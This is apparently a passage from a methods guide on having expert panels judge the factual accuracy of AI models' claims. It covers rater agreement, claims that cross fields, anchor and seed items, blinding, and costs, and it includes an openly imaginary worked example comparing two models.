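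Abu Ahmad and colleagues covered five broad fields with two raters in each. Of the ten raters, two had doctorates, five master's degrees and three bachelor's degrees. Agreement on whether claims were factual ranged from a kappa of 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in the arts and humanities, which they attribute to greater subjectivity about what counts as a scientific fact.

Poor matching of raters to claims may have contributed. The researchers narrowed the other four fields to suit the raters, for example by limiting the life sciences to medicine and engineering to materials science. They did not narrow the arts and humanities, so the same two people judged claims about Jacques Derrida's philosophy and a gymnasium in ancient Athens. Two raters per field are also too few to distinguish a difficult field from an unusual pair of raters. A third rater in each field would give three pairs to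 compare.

### Claims that cross fields

Some claims need more than one kind of specialist. The claim "Free flu vaccines for schoolchildren would save the health service money" depends on how many illnesses the vaccines prevent, a medical question, and on whether treating those illnesses would cost more than the vaccines, an economic one. Wu and colleagues avoided this by telling physicians to judge only medical harm to the patient and ignore financial effects. A panel rating factual accuracy can't ignore financial effects if the model has made a claim about cost.

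The organisers should assign each claim to the field whose evidence would settle it, whatever the subject of the original question. They can often split a claim that needs two kinds of evidence. In the vaccine example, the doctors would first judge a claim about prevented illness, and the economists would then judge the savings, taking the doctors' verdict and source as given. Splitting the claim means that no one has to guess about another field, although it takes longer and any medical mistake carries over into the economic verdict.

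If a claim can't be split, two experts could come from the field that supplies most of the evidence and one from the other field. Any disagreement should go to a second round, so that the two can't outvote the third expert on that expert's own subject.

Experts from neighbouring fields may also read the same word differently. Two of Abu Ahmad and colleagues' raters disagreed over whether anyone could check the claim that migration caused by climate change "can create fertile ground for conflict". One found the claim too vague, while the other took "conflict" to mean any kind of conflict. The rubric should define such words before the experts start rating.

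### Twelve experts and 400 claims

The experts, models and verdicts in this example are imaginary. The panel has three doctors, three lawyers, three economists and three historians, and the experts in each field come from different workplaces. They compare two AI models, P and Q.

Both models answer 180 questions, 45 in each field. The organisers take one claim at random from each answer, which gives 360 claims and avoids counting related claims. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every claim belongs to only one field. The three experts in that field judge it.

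All twelve experts judge the other 40 claims, which are anchor items, ten from each field. These claims come from the models' answers to 20 further questions and do not count towards the scores. The panel gives 1,560 verdicts in all (40 × 12 + 360 × 3), or 130 per expert.

The anchor items are the only link between the fields. Research on exams supports this arrangement. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all raters score one common set when most test-takers will get only one rating. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* reports that six shared recordings were enough for a minimal link between raters of a spoken English test. In the hate speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol used, 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each provided the scale for about 50,000 comments.

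But exam raters usually share a subject, while this panel covers several. A lawyer who rejects a true medical claim may be a strict rater or may just not know medicine. Each anchor item therefore comes with the source passages needed to judge it, and all twelve experts see the same passages. The experts search for their own evidence only on claims in their field.

Twenty of the forty anchor items are also seed questions. Ten are true claims that the organisers have confirmed, and ten contain a planted error, which ensures that experts have enough claims to reject. *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, a guide from the rating-software maker Winsteps, recommends at least 30 observations of each rater or item and ten of each rating category. The forty anchors are enough to meet the 30-observation target for each expert, but each anchor falls short of it with only twelve verdicts.

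### Hiding the models and mixing the claims

Experts see each claim with the question and the date of the answer. The organisers remove the models' names, distinctive formatting and citations. Most of the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study saw answers without citations, because the choice and style of sources might reveal which system wrote an answer. The researchers also hid the systems' identities during the statistical analysis, which takes no extra effort and is worth copying.

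Each expert works through ten sessions of 13 claims in their own random order. Each session contains four anchors and nine claims from the expert's field, with claims from the two models mixed together so that any drift in the expert's severity affects both models about equally. Claims from the two models' answers to the same question appear in different sessions, so that experts judge each claim against the evidence and not against the other model's claims.

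After a practice round, the organisers freeze the rubric and publish the analysis rules. Experts record "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell", with a reason and, where possible, a source.

### Processing the verdicts

The table shows five of the claims, with S for supported, C for contradicted and ? for cannot tell.

| Claim | First round | Second round | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Metformin does not usually cause weight gain." | S, S, S | Not sent | Supported |
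| "People with kidney disease should not take metformin." | S, C, C | C, C, C | Not supported |
| "A US federal appeals court's rulings bind every federal court in the country." | C, C, C | Not sent | Not supported |
| "The tax cut raised government revenue." | S, S, ? | S, S, S | Supported |
| "Most historians now blame several countries for the war." | S, ?, S | S, ?, S | Contested |

In the calculations, "contradicted" and "cannot tell" both count as not supported, though the organisers publish them separately. The next table covers the first round, and its last column gives the number of anchors that each of the three experts accepted.

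| Field | Claims that split the experts | Agreement between pairs | Alpha | When one rejects a claim, another agrees | Anchors accepted, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10 of 90 | 93% | 0.64 | 68% | 26, 27, 25 |
| Law | 13 of 90 | 90% | 0.60 | 66% | 24, 25, 23 |
| Economics | 21 of 90 | 84% | 0.48 | 57% | 26, 28, 27 |
| History | 26 of 90 | 81% | 0.39 | 51% | 25, 19, 25 |

The average expert accepts 25 anchors. If two experts typically disagree on a fifth of the anchors, chance alone would move an expert's count by about two. Only the second historian, who accepts 19, is clearly more severe than the rest. This historian was also alone in rejecting 11 history claims. Even so, leaving out this historian's verdicts would raise alpha in history only from 0.39 to 0.41, because the other two often disagree with each other.

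The seed questions help show whether this severity is a fault. The second historian caught all ten planted errors but rejected three of the ten true claims, scoring 17 out of 20. The other experts scored between 15 and 19. The organisers had decided in advance to weight experts equally and to remove only those who scored below 13. That rule has an 87% chance of removing someone who guesses at random, and a 0.6% chance of removing an expert who is right 85% of the time. All the experts therefore stay, with equal weight. The seeds came with source passages, so they test careful reading more than knowledge of a field, and would be a poor reason to give one historian more weight than another.

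All 70 split claims go to a second round. Each expert reviews their own verdict, then reads their colleagues' reasons with the names removed, and privately records a final verdict. The experts become unanimous on 48 claims and stay divided on 22. Outside specialists also recheck 30 randomly chosen claims on which the experts were unanimous from the start, doing their own search for evidence. They find no mistakes, so the error rate among such claims is probably below 10%.

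### The score and the contested claims

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimously supported | 157 | 139 |
| Unanimously not supported | 14 | 28 |
| Contested | 9 | 13 |
| **Score by majority vote** | **91%** | **82%** |
| Score if every contested claim fails | 87% | 77% |
| Score if every contested claim passes | 92% | 84% |

The 95% confidence interval is 86 to 94% for Model P and 75 to 87% for Model Q. These intervals allow for the choice of claims but not for the choice of experts. Judging by the anchors, experts' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about three percentage points after allowing for chance. Averaging over twelve experts reduces this to about 0.9 points, so including it would widen the intervals only slightly.

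Model P leads by 9.4 points, with an interval of 2.4 to 16.5 if the claims are independent. Because both models answered the same questions, the organisers should also recalculate the interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions, keeping both models' claims for each question together. Feng and colleagues resampled questions for their main intervals, then resampled physicians as a check.

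The organisers publish the 22 contested claims with the experts' reasons. Ten are about history and eight about economics, so a reader who cares mainly about medicine or law can ignore most of them.

A panel of this size can detect only large differences. The imaginary models have far more rejected claims than the real models in NewsBench. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.2-point gap that Wilde and colleagues measured between Claude and Gemini, a team would need about 3,700 claims from each model. With three experts per claim, that is roughly 22,000 verdicts in total.

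### What depends on the method

The organisers could have calculated the scores in several other ways. The severity adjustment in the second row is a simple version of the Rasch method. It shifts each field's log-odds of acceptance by the difference between that field's experts and the whole panel on the anchors.

| Method | Model P | Model Q | History | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of first-round verdicts | 88% | 80% | 80% | 82% |
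| The same average, adjusted for severity | 88% | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| Majority vote in the first round | 91% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Majority vote after the second round | 91% | 82% | 86% | 83% |

Model P scores eight or nine points higher than Model Q under every method. The same experts rated both models, so a strict historian lowers both scores. Model P would still score higher, 87% against 84%, even if all its contested claims failed and all of Model Q's passed.

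Which field scores lowest depends on the method. History comes last on first-round verdicts, and economics comes last after a severity adjustment or a second round. The historians accepted fewer anchors than average and the economists accepted more, so part of the gap in their raw scores came from how strictly the experts judged, not from the models. Each score also has a standard error of about four points, with 90 claims in each field. The organisers should report that both models did worse in these two fields than in medicine on this sample, but should not rank history against economics.

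The results were similarly mixed when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted real ratings of AI summaries. The top of the ranking changed, but the systems with no training for the task stayed near the bottom. Large differences are more likely than small ones to hold when the method changes, so organisers should run several reasonable methods and report any conclusion that changes.

### Hours, and what to cut first

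Suppose an anchor takes three minutes, because the evidence is supplied, and a claim in the expert's field takes eight. Each expert then spends 14 hours on the first round. The table also includes a three-hour practice round for each expert, ten minutes per expert for each second-round claim, and twenty minutes for each outside check.

| Expert hours | Full design | Half the budget |
|---|---|---|
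| Practice round | 36 | 24 |
| Anchor items | 24 | 24 |
| Other claims | 144 | 57 |
| Second round | 35 | 13 |
| Outside checks | 10 | 7 |
| **Total** | **249** | **125** |

These times are guesses, and the organisers should replace them with times measured in the practice round. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five qualities, which leaves little time to look anything up. The times also exclude the organisers' own work, including recruitment, which may be slow. Feng and colleagues report that emails went to 12,000 physicians and 149 completed the survey.

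The automatic third verdict is the first thing to cut. Two experts can judge each claim, with the third judging it only if they disagree. The majority verdict will be the same as if all three had judged every claim, because two experts who agree already form a majority. In the example, the third expert would be needed on about 47 of the 360 claims, which saves 313 verdicts, or 42 hours. About 23 of the 70 split claims would look unanimous, so the panel would lose some evidence of disagreement. The organisers should mix the extra claims into the third expert's ordinary sessions, so that nobody knows which ones caused a disagreement.

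The next cut reduces the number of claims from 360 to 200. With 100 claims per model, the interval around Model P's nine-point lead would run from about 0 to 19 points, so the panel could barely tell the models apart. Shortening the practice round to two hours and rechecking 20 unanimous claims instead of 30 brings the total down to half.

A team that only wants to know which model is better could also drop the 20 anchors that are not seed questions, because the experts' severity affects both models. The 12 hours saved would be enough for about 34 more claims. A team that needs a separate result for each field should keep all the anchors and cover two fields thoroughly rather than spread the same effort over four.
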